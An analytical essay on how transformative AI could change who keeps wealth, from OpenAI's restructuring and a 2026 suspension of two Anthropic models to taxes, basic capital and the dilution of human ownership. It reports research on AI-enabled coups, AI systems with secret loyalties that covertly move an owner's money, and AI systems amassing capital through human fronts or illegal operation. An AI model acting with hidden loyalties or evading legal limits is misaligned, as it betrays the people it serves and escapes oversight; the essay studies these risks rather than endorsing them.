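Investors wanted the cap removed. In early 2025, after OpenAI had announced plans for a new structure, Astral Codex Ten quoted one who hoped for a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside". OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Investors received ordinary shares without a cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the cap and received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price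 rose enough. It kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

The new terms may be better for the foundation if the company is moderately successful, because the foundation no longer has to wait until investors have made their fortunes. They are much better for investors if the company achieves the extreme success that the cap was designed for. The people in charge changed who would receive the profits without breaking the law or seizing anyone's property. They favoured investors because they wanted to raise more money, and leaders who no longer needed investors could negotiate a change against them.

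### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Company leaders are subject to the state. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern sales abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

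Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The letter contained no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had examined the technique and found that it exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

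Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, described the export controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had just filed confidentially to list its shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that investors might now doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the forefront of AI if the government kept singling it out.

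Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company restored access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, 2026). The owners kept all their shares, but for eighteen days the company could not sell its best products, and no vote of its shareholders or directors could have changed that. By November public investors valued the company at well above $965 billion, so owners who did not sell suffered no lasting loss.

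The government may have relented partly because its action achieved little. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors. But both reasons apply only when the leading company has close rivals. If one company were years ahead of everyone else, the government would have less to lose by restricting its model and much more to gain by taking it over.

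The episode also tests how far the law protects owners. An executive order signed in June set up what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory licence not authorised by statute. Yet by 26 June OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the arrangement as an involuntary licensing system in practice. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also called it de facto licensing and noted that the government had still not published the framework. Courts have nothing to review when a company complies with a request.

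The American constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but gives much weaker protection against limits on how owners use their property. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Eighteen days is short compared with 32 months, and an AI company's value lies almost entirely in using its models, so its shareholders could lose a great deal without ever having a strong claim to compensation.

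Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, including autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In its filing for the public offering, Anthropic warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). An official's hostility may be a more immediate risk to the investor's $800 million than outright seizure.

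### Borretti's argument that the rich will lose everything

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects governments to go much further. The essay is a reply to people who hope that shares in an AI company will secure their future. It assumes that transformative AI has arrived. Society then has machines at the bottom doing the work, a state at the top enforcing property rights, and a thin layer of owners in between. The argument has three premises:

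- Production does not need the owners, because machines also manage the companies.
- The state needs the owners' cooperation much less than before, because machines can fight its wars and run its offices.
- A state under serious threat will take the owners' assets, and will lose little by doing so.

Borretti imagines a war in which the government wants to requisition aircraft and factories. The owners sue, so the state arrests them and transfers their shares. The next day, generals and members of Congress sit on the board of the arms maker Raytheon, and the AI that runs the company keeps building missiles. A human manager might have resigned or worked less hard out of loyalty to the previous owners, but an AI that reliably follows its legal owner's instructions would work just as well for the new one, so companies that make their AI more obedient also make their shareholders easier to replace.

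Borretti then argues that machines will eventually displace the state's human leaders too. The argument about the rich does not depend on this, because it applies even if humans keep control of AI.

### Whether production still needs owners

Besides managing their capital, owners decide how much of each year's income to reinvest. Trammell and Patel point out that after full automation, a lower saving rate would permanently slow growth. Owners who fear expropriation have a reason to spend their money while they have it. If they expect a 5 per cent chance of seizure each year, they will want a return roughly 5 percentage points higher before they invest. That would stop most investment in an economy where capital earns 3 per cent, but would matter much less in one where it earns 40 per cent.

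A state could also do the saving itself. Trammell and Patel observe that if large pools of capital earn higher returns than small ones, it would be efficient for the state to own all capital. They think the main reason to keep private property at that stage would be to prevent power from concentrating. So Borretti's first premise largely holds, because private owners would be useful as a safeguard against tyranny, which a would-be tyrant has no reason to preserve.

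Borretti allows for one way the premise could fail. An economy in which people keep working productively alongside AI might outperform one run by machines alone, because people could specialise in whatever they were least bad at. Even then, the state would need only the people with useful skills, which many owners might lack.

### Whether the state still needs the owners' cooperation

The usual argument that property will stay safe is that countries with secure property rights grow richer, so governments protect owners out of self-interest. Borretti replies that this was true only because people who fear losing their property work and invest less. Competition between countries also gives governments a reason not to seize property, and that reason does not depend on human work.

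Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, partly because higher returns would let owners shift their wealth between countries faster by redirecting new investment. Suppose an owner has equal sums in two countries and starts putting all new investment in the second. At a return of 5 per cent, the second country would have twice as much of the owner's capital as the first after about eight years. At 40 per cent, it would take little more than a year. Robot factories could also operate in places with no skilled workers. Trammell and Patel add that the country attracting the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. A government that frightened investors away could therefore fall dangerously behind.

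Competition between states for capital protects new investment better than old, because owners can't move a data centre abroad to avoid seizure once it is built. Rivalry between states also makes war more likely to seem imminent, and Borretti expects seizures in wartime. A government might respect property for decades to attract capital, then seize everything in the first month of a war.

Owners may still have political influence, since they can pay for campaigns, hire former officials and buy newspapers. Borretti recognises that the argument depends on this point and simply denies that the rich have much power. The events of June 2026 partly support both sides. A company worth nearly a trillion dollars could not prevent the withdrawal of its main products, but it got the decision reversed in under three weeks. Some of its influence came from customers and some from skilled staff, and full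 automation would remove the influence that came from staff.

Ordinary people might keep enough power to restrain the state. Many fear that democracy will fade once governments no longer need workers. Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from "being sufficient for destruction" as well as from "being necessary for production", and that destructive power could remain widespread, as with a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus. They do not want that, but think a society could design a milder way for people without useful labour to insist on a say in its laws. They compare this to exercise, which people had to take up deliberately once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

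The suggestion is vague, and Trammell and Patel concede that a state with robot soldiers could suppress a revolt more easily. Lasting popular power could also hurt the rich as well as protect them. A public that could stop a dictator from seizing family homes might be happy for the state to take a billionaire's shares. Of the three households, the homeowner would gain the most, because so many voters own homes.

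### Whether seizure would cost the state little

American courts have already faced something close to Borretti's scenario. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do it. The ruling protected the owners only because Truman obeyed it and gave the mills back. It also would not have stopped a seizure that Congress supported, because the judges objected mainly to the lack of approval from Congress.

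A state at war may not need to own factories. During the Second World War, American car companies built tanks and aircraft engines under government contracts, and their shareholders kept the companies. The policy researcher Séb Krier objects to treating ownership as decisive, and regulation shows why it might not be. If a government can tell an AI company what to build, whom to serve and when to shut a model down, it has most of what it wants without expropriating the company. Owners would then keep their shares and perhaps their dividends, but very little control.

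When governments have gone further, owners have kept whatever some other power could protect. In March 1938 Mexico expropriated the property of foreign oil companies after a dispute over wages. The companies organised a boycott, many foreign engineers left, and production fell at first. The American companies eventually received about $24 million, far less than they had claimed. They got that much because the Mexican and American governments wanted good relations during the Second World War. If AI could have done the engineers' work, Mexico would have avoided much of the disruption, but it would still have had to deal with the United States.

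Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in October 2003. The government then demanded enormous back taxes from his oil company, Yukos, and auctioned its main production unit, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. The former owners mostly kept what they held abroad. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

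The Yukos case supports Borretti's view that wealth provides little political power against a determined state. It also undermines the idea that investors reliably punish expropriation, because foreign investment in Russia grew over the next few years as oil prices rose. But other tycoons who stayed out of opposition politics generally kept their fortunes, at least for a time. If a few people controlled AI, a similar outcome looks more likely than the complete disappearance of the rich. Owners would keep their property on condition that they supported the people in charge.

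### If a faction seizes power

Most seizures of property require many people to cooperate. They have to draft the order, freeze the bank accounts, alter the share register and evict the owner, and any of them might refuse or warn the press. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. They write in their summary that even dictators today "rely on others to maintain their power". Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

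Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers, each of which would weaken an owner's position. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them, leaving nobody to refuse an order to seize property unlawfully. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so an AI that managed the owner's money might serve someone else and could transfer the money at a chosen moment. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, and their AI lawyers would then outmatch the owner's, even in an honest court.

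The safety of property would depend largely on how the faction took power. Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) distinguishes a military coup, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who dismantles checks and balances. An elected leader who wanted to look legitimate would probably keep the courts and the stock exchange open but use them selectively, much as Russia did against Yukos. A private group with its own robot army would have less need for courts or a stock exchange. It might still honour the claims of foreigners who supplied it with chips or raw materials, until it could supply itself.

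Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. These measures are meant to prevent coups, but they would also benefit property owners, because seizing their property would again require the agreement of people or systems that one group did not control.

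### Which claims would be cheapest to honour

Even a small yearly risk of expropriation makes a permanent ranking of fortunes unlikely. A fortune that faces a 1 per cent risk each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and at 5 per cent the chance falls below 1 per cent. Owners can improve their odds by spreading their wealth across several countries, as the Yukos shareholders partly had, but this would not help against a group that controlled all of those countries.

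A group in control might find it easy to be generous in absolute terms. If total wealth grew 29-fold in ten years, as in the earlier illustration, the group could let everyone keep as much as they own today, after inflation, by giving up less than 4 per cent of the total. Letting the homeowner keep the house would take almost nothing from the group and pose no threat to it.

The investor's shares in AI companies are different, because they are claims on the machines that give the group its power. The group could repay the investor's original $800 million, perhaps several times over, and keep the companies. The investor would be as rich as before in absolute terms, but would lose the share of the new economy that the investment was supposed to buy. The renter has no property to lose, but their vote might no longer count.

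## What taxes and shared ownership would do to fortunes

A government that respects property can still change what a fortune is worth to its owner. It can take part of the income, for example by taxing dividends. It can transfer ownership, for example by requiring companies to hand over some of their shares. It can also transfer control by giving someone else the votes. These can happen separately. A 90 per cent tax on dividends leaves an owner with every share and every vote, and a gift of non-voting shares gives the recipient income and ownership but no control.

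### Paying people an income or giving them capital

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every person. No country has adopted one permanently. An equal payment leaves the dollar gap between any two people unchanged, so Growiec and colleagues conclude that its effect on inequality depends mainly on the tax that pays for it. Universal basic capital instead gives every person a share in productive assets. People would have to be barred from selling their shares or buying other people's, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

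Taxing capital income and sharing out capital can at first produce the same incomes. Suppose capital other than homes averages $400,000 a person, close to today's American figure, and earns 20 per cent a year. A 30 per cent tax on that income would pay everyone a basic income of $24,000 a year. If the government instead provided basic capital by dividing 30 per cent of that capital equally, everyone would receive a $120,000 stake, which would also earn $24,000 a year. Someone with $1 billion would have an income of about $140 million under either policy, down from $200 million. But they would still own the whole $1 billion under the tax, compared with about $700 million under basic capital.

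A basic income fixed at $24,000 would soon become trivial as the economy grew, so the law would have to tie it to total capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. Growiec and colleagues argue that basic capital needs no such rule, because its value rises with the capital stock.

That is true only if people's stakes grow as fast as everyone else's capital. If all capital grows by 15 per cent a year, a person with a $120,000 stake must reinvest $18,000 of the $24,000 it earns to keep up, which leaves $6,000 to spend. Someone who spends all $24,000 will own a shrinking share of the total. A permanent tax would also collect 30 per cent of the income from new capital, without requiring its beneficiaries to save. So a single transfer of shares may help people without savings less than a permanent tax at the same rate, as long as the tax stays in place.

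### Taxes on capital, spending, land and AI use

The other policies differ mainly in what they tax:

| Policy | What it changes | Effect on a large fortune | Effect on a person with no assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Income | Depends on the tax that pays for it | Regular payment |
| Basic capital | Ownership, and control if the shares have votes | Loses part of its assets | A stake they cannot sell |
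| Capital tax | Income | Grows more slowly | Gains from payments, but wages may fall |
| Consumption tax | What income can buy | Grows as before but buys less | Gains if the payment exceeds the tax they pay |
| Land tax | Income from land | Small, unless the fortune is in land | Small but dependable payment |
| Tax on AI use | Income from AI software | Hurts shares in AI companies at first | Payment that may fade |

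The last four rows assume that the government pays out the revenue equally.

A consumption tax reduces absolute wealth without changing relative wealth. If the owner of $1 billion earns $200 million a year and spends $20 million of it, a 50 per cent sales tax cuts what the $20 million can buy by a third, but the fortune still grows by 18 per cent. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax would neither discourage saving nor stop capital from becoming concentrated. A progressive tax could do more to prevent concentration, though rich people might postpone their spending until a later government lowered the rate. Growiec and colleagues add that consumption taxes may fail after full automation if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

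Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax. But a land tax cannot exceed the rent, or nobody would want to own the land. At 5 per cent of national income, the rent from natural resources would be roughly $4,500 a person each year in the United States today. Governments could collect more from urban land, and more still if machines made land scarcer. A land tax would cost homeowners proportionally more than investors, whose wealth is mostly in shares.

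A tax on AI use, such as a charge for each unit of text a model processes, could reduce inequality quickly, because few people own AI companies. But Growiec and colleagues rank it as the least effective policy in the long run, because software's share of income falls towards zero in their model. The tax would raise more revenue if a monopoly kept AI prices high.

Growiec and colleagues also consider auctioning permits for building robots and computing power and paying the proceeds to citizens, a proposal from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario by the AI Futures Project. The permits work much like a capital tax but are harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

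### Who would control the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals by how much control they give ordinary people over machines. Philanthropy gives them none. Basic income gives them only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds assets for the public, can also vote as a shareholder. Basic capital can let citizens cast those shareholder votes themselves. The most extreme option would give each citizen a device that could shut down or even destroy some of the machines. Trammell and Ho acknowledge its immense risks and include it to show how far the principle could go.

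Control might matter because politicians could stop the payments once the economy no longer needs workers and workers can no longer gain leverage by striking. Trammell and Ho also give the opposing case that rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. This is evidence that support can continue when the economy doesn't need people's work, but workers who pay for pensions expect to be old one day, while owners of capital would not expect to become poor.

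People who want control could buy shares with their basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should choose for them. But some would save too little, and those who did save would not be paid for also protecting their neighbours from a concentration of power. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and might use its votes more effectively than millions of individual shareholders.

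### The tax that stops a fortune pulling ahead

In the earlier example of two savers, one fortune grows by 18 per cent a year and the other by 12 per cent. A yearly tax at rate t on the faster fortune equalises them if:

1.18 × (1 − t) = 1.12

This gives t = 5.1 per cent. A $1 billion fortune grows to $1.18 billion, the owner pays $60 million in tax, and $1.12 billion remains. The tax equals 30 per cent of the year's $200 million income.

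The economist Gabriel Zucman proposes a lower rate, a minimum tax of 2 per cent a year on fortunes above $100 million. Carl Rhodes, reviewing Zucman's *We Need to Tax Billionaires* for UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, reports that billionaires' wealth has grown by about 6 per cent a year, so the tax would take about a third of the growth. In the two-saver example, it would slow the divergence without stopping it:

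| Yearly tax on the faster-growing fortune | Its size after 50 years, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| None | 14 times |
| 2% | 5 times |
| 5.1% | Equal |

If capital earned 5 instead of 20 per cent, the fortunes would grow by 4.5 and 3 per cent with the same saving habits, and a tax of 1.4 per cent would be enough. A tax designed for today's returns could therefore be far too low after full automation.

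Zucman proposes taxing wealth because the very rich have little taxable income. They keep profits inside holding companies, and gains on their shares usually aren't taxable until they sell. In France, middle-class people pay about 50 per cent of their income in taxes of all kinds, while the richest pay 13 per cent. The investor's private AI shares could multiply in value for years without producing any taxable income.

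Trammell and Patel suggest two other ways to stop patient savers' fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's. One is to tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend before they died, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. The other is to require rich people to spend a minimum amount, as American foundations must. If both savers had to spend 40 per cent of their income, neither's fortune could outgrow the other's, though the economy would also grow more slowly.

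### Why capital may leave faster when returns are high

A higher tax, like the threat of expropriation, drives capital abroad. Owners leave their existing machines where they are and make new investments in other countries. In the earlier example, an owner who did this would have twice as much capital in the second country as in the first after about eight years at a return of 5 per cent. Trammell and Patel calculate that it would take no more than a year at a return of 100 per cent.

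Capital moves abroad faster because it wears out and becomes obsolete. AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, so a country where nobody replaces them loses about half of this capital in two years. Some robot factories might also operate in international waters or space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

Rich countries can now put pressure on tax havens. In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law that threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that failed to report their American account holders. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a lasting tax on capital would need an international agreement, and hope that AI could help monitor and enforce one.

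Some policies are less vulnerable to companies and owners moving abroad. A public fund that owns shares receives its dividends wherever the company moves. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions on their domestic sales, which companies could avoid only by giving up domestic customers. A tax on citizens' worldwide wealth would also be harder to escape, because owners would have to move themselves as well as their machines.

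### Whether workers would pay for a capital tax

Albrecht objects that a capital tax could hurt the people it is meant to help, even if every country imposed it. Savers want a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they fund fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages.

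The effect can be large. Suppose savers insist on their old after-tax return and the government imposes a 20 per cent tax on capital income. The return before tax must then rise by a quarter. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and no depreciation, the long-run results are:

| Capital share of income | Change in wages | Change in workers' income if they receive all the revenue |
|---|---|---|
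| One third | −11% | −2% |
| 60% | −28% | −7% |

Workers lose more when capital has a larger share of income, which is the situation in which a tax on it looks most attractive.

The objection holds if production still needs workers and savers have time to adjust. It is weaker in the first years of a tax, because the machines already exist and workers receive the revenue before wages have fallen much. It does not apply to land, because the supply of land does not depend on saving.

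In Korinek and Suh's model, wages no longer depend on the number of machines after full automation, so a tax on capital income would slow growth without lowering wages. Savers might still invest heavily. If capital earned 40 per cent after depreciation, a 50 per cent tax would leave 20 per cent, well above the 3 to 5 per cent that Albrecht thinks savers require.

A capital tax may also do little to protect jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate. If replacing workers adds $10 million to profits, a 30 per cent tax reduces the gain to $7 million, so the firm still profits from automating. A charge on each robot could change the decision, because it raises the cost of automating. Albrecht's result is compatible with this one because it concerns how much people save.

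### The public proposals of 2026

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make redistribution easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. They also think people regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But in November 2026 California's voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. The union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education. According to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026), opponents spent more than ten times as much as supporters. The $378 million was less than 0.4 per cent of the revenue the union expected.

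Voters also passed a measure that makes future wealth taxes much harder to enact (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). The union plans to try again in 2028. Californians did approve a tax on high incomes in the same election (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*, 2026). An income tax could leave most of the investor's gains untaxed until the investor sells shares.

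The rejected tax would have done little to stop the largest fortunes from pulling ahead. A fortune growing by 18 per cent a year recovers from a 5 per cent loss in under four months. The loss would have erased about one year of its gains relative to fortunes growing by 12 per cent.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger measure, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales, giving the federal government half of each company. A board of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress.

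Sanders estimated that the fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year. The bill limits spending to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, so payments of that size would require a fund of nearly $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $1.3 trillion at their recent valuations, enough to pay less than $200 a person. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Anthropic plans to pay none.

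Sanders also wants the public to be able to stop harmful decisions. Ordinary shares alone would not allow this at Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes them. The bill would have to give the public shares with more votes or change the company's voting rules.

Other ideas are less definite. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably require long-term income support. He named company taxes, a higher capital gains tax and universal capital accounts as possible methods. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may want public investment as insurance against regulation,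 Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

### What owners give voluntarily

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund started with 5 per cent of the company's shares. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). If each 50 per cent rise is measured from the last, the fund could reach 15 per cent after a tenfold rise in the company's value. The fund might give money to charities or directly to groups such as displaced workers, but the company owns the fund and the board decides whether to add shares. In late October Anthropic had not decided who would receive the money or how to govern the fund (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund*, 2026).

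The seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their equity come to about $112 billion at the offering price. Roughly half of employees also take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they promise to charity. The company says these commitments together total about 20 per cent of its shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares were worth about $280 billion at the offering price, enough for a single payment of roughly $800 to every American.

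These commitments are very large for philanthropy but small as a substitute for wages, and they leave a great deal of wealth in private hands. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, reports that Anthropic's founders and employees together have as much wealth as the poorest third of Americans.

No complete count exists of what the very rich have given, partly because American donors don't have to publish their private gifts. The Gates Foundation spent more than $100 billion in its first 25 years. Warren Buffett, one of its main donors, promised in 2006 to give away most of a fortune then worth about $45 billion. By mid-2025 he had given more than $60 billion and still had about $150 billion. If returns rise to 20 per cent, even very generous people could keep such promises and still grow richer, unless they give much faster.

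Trammell and Ho imagine a society in which owners support everyone else because each owner's cooperation with the others depends on it. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since the owners could renegotiate at any time.

### What the three households would receive

Suppose AI stays under human control, the renter's salary has fallen to $21,000, and capital other than homes earns 20 per cent. The government either taxes capital income at 30 per cent and pays everyone $24,000, or gives everyone $120,000 of basic capital:

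| | Yearly income without redistribution | Yearly income under either policy | Capital owned under the tax | Capital owned under basic capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | $21,000 | $45,000 | None | $120,000 |
| Homeowner | $40,000 | $52,000 | $200,000 and the house | $260,000 and the house |
| Investor | $200 million | $140 million | $1 billion | $700 million |

The figures count each household as one person and leave out the homeowner's wages. The homeowner gains because their index fund is smaller than the average holding of $400,000. A household with exactly $400,000 would neither gain nor lose.

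With redistribution, the investor would still have about 3,100 times the renter's income, compared with 9,500 times without it. If the investor reinvested 90 per cent of the after-tax income, the fortune would double about every six years. A flat tax would also slow the growth of the homeowner's fund in the same proportion, so only the equal payment would help the homeowner catch up with the investor.

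Sanders's bill would affect the investor more abruptly. If it covered all the companies in the investor's private portfolio, it would cut that $800 million to about $400 million. By Sanders's estimate, the renter would receive $1,000 a year. The homeowner would receive the same payment but lose half the value of any AI stocks in the index fund.

The renter depends most on the policy lasting. Under the 30 per cent tax, more than half of the renter's income would come from a payment that a later government could cut. Basic capital would give the renter a legal claim to the assets, but the renter could not sell the stake if a government seemed likely to cancel it.

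## Whether ownership survives if AI is not controlled

If nobody controls AI, owners could keep every legal right they have today and still lose most of what those rights are worth, without anyone deciding to tax or expropriate them. This could happen over decades, while courts and stock exchanges kept working, or AI systems could take over within days.

### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

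The AI researcher Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could begin by owning all the world's capital and still lose their leading position in the economy, even if nobody stole from them. He gives five reasons and compares today's owners with the landowners of the Industrial Revolution. He is replying to the hopeful view that under full automation people would live like landlords, collecting the income from machines they own.

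The most valuable kinds of capital may change. Capital was mostly farmland before factories and railways, which were riskier investments but earned more. Industrialists could also keep building mills, while landowners could not make more land. AI might create assets that seem as unfamiliar as factories once did, and people who own today's assets would have to recognise the new ones and switch to them in time.

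Millidge doubts that anyone can avoid this problem by buying a little of everything. Most growth in a technological revolution comes from new companies, while index funds hold established ones. Small investors already have trouble buying into private companies, and a very profitable young company might shut out large investors too, because it can pay for its own growth. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and bought the next with the profits.

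Some of the gains would also go to AI systems that trade on their own account. To prevent this, people would need to monopolize something the systems could not do without and charge each system the most it would pay. Suppose an hour of computing power is worth $120 to one system, $150 to another and $200 to a third. If the owners of the computing power can't tell the systems apart, the best single price they can charge is $120. The systems then keep $110 of the $470 total, which they can invest. Feudal landlords could take nearly all of a tenant's surplus because they knew roughly what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory on the same site would earn.

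Once AI systems own some capital, that capital earns returns too, and people start each new round of investment with a slightly smaller share. Millidge expects fast growth to speed up this dilution, because new industries would replace old ones more often.

Owners have less power over a company than its managers do. Managers know the business in detail, whereas an investor with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Owners can usually stop only the worst abuses. If AI systems ran the companies and worked far too fast for shareholders to follow, people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

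### How quickly a leak dilutes people's share

If 1 per cent of what people own passes to AI systems in each round of investment, people's share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to half after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 230.

People could still become much richer. If total wealth grew by 10 per cent each round, it would multiply by about 718 over 69 rounds, and people's half would be worth about 359 times what they started with. The homeowner's $200,000 index fund would be worth about $72 million if it kept pace with other people's holdings. But if land prices had risen in line with total wealth, the fund would buy only half as much land as before.

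The speed depends heavily on whether the leak applies to everything people own or only to their gains:

| What passes to AI systems each round, if total wealth grows by 10% | Rounds until people own half |
|---|---|
| 1% of everything people own | 69 |
| 1% of people's gains | 762 |
| 50% of people's gains | 15 |

Millidge thinks established owners probably receive less than half of the new value in today's economy, which is closest to the last row. But the rest goes mainly to other people, such as the founders of new companies, so humanity's share does not fall. A round also has no fixed length. 69 rounds would take a human lifetime if each lasted a year, but less than six years if each lasted a month.

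Wealth can also flow back to people through taxes. Suppose 1 per cent of people's wealth leaks to AI systems each round, while a tax returns 4 per cent of the systems' wealth to people. People's share would then settle at 80 per cent. It would shrink towards nothing only if people were unable or unwilling to tax property that AI systems hold. Millidge expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, so such a tax might be possible for some time.

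### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The usual history of the British aristocracy fits Millidge's argument well. In that account, farm prices collapsed in the 1870s, landowners could not adapt to an industrial economy, and inheritance taxes completed their decline. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) tested this account using probate records, which value a person's estate at death. The records cover 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years.

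Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but peers' average wealth, adjusted for inflation, rose over the same period and began to fall only after the First World War. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers put the average at over £20 million in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, all in recent prices. The average peer remained among the richest 1 per cent of Britons throughout the twentieth century.

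Other rich people's share of British wealth fell at about the same time. The richest 1 per cent owned about 70 per cent around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 per cent in 1920 and later reached 80 per cent. Peers seem to have lost wealth mainly because they were rich, and much less because they owned the wrong kind of capital.

It is harder to establish whether families kept their wealth by moving into industry, because a probate record gives a total without listing the assets. Bond and Morton suggest that peers had invested outside farming, since their wealth did not follow farmland prices. But the probate figures leave out land held under legal settlements, which included many of the great estates. A fall in land prices might therefore not show up in them, which weakens the inference.

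*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, offers a better test by comparing old landed families with businessmen who had recently become peers. The businessmen were much richer at first, but the difference later disappeared, so a fortune made in industry was no safer over several generations than one based on land.

The records start too late to cover the first decades of industrialisation, when landowners' wealth may have fallen most relative to industrialists'. Britain is also a favourable case, since landowners in Russia lost everything in the revolution of 1917. Still, the evidence suggests that a family can stay rich through a complete change in technology if the state keeps protecting its property. Keeping its share of national wealth or its political power is harder. Peers' average wealth was beginning to recover by the 1980s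 and eventually returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to the size of the economy. Meanwhile, new political parties and limits on the House of Lords had ended the peers' dominance of government.

### Whether AI systems could own property

The comparison with landowners fails in one important way, because industrialists were people and could own factories and sue anyone who took them. AI systems have no such rights today. In the example of the three systems renting computing power, the $110 they keep would belong to the companies that run them, and so to those companies' shareholders, which means wealth would move from one group of people to another.

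AI systems can accumulate property only if the law changes or people find ways around it. Growiec and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A country might recognise AI systems as legal persons. A company's managers might let an AI system make agreements on its behalf because they expect this to win customers and raise profits. An AI system could also use a human as a front or operate illegally.

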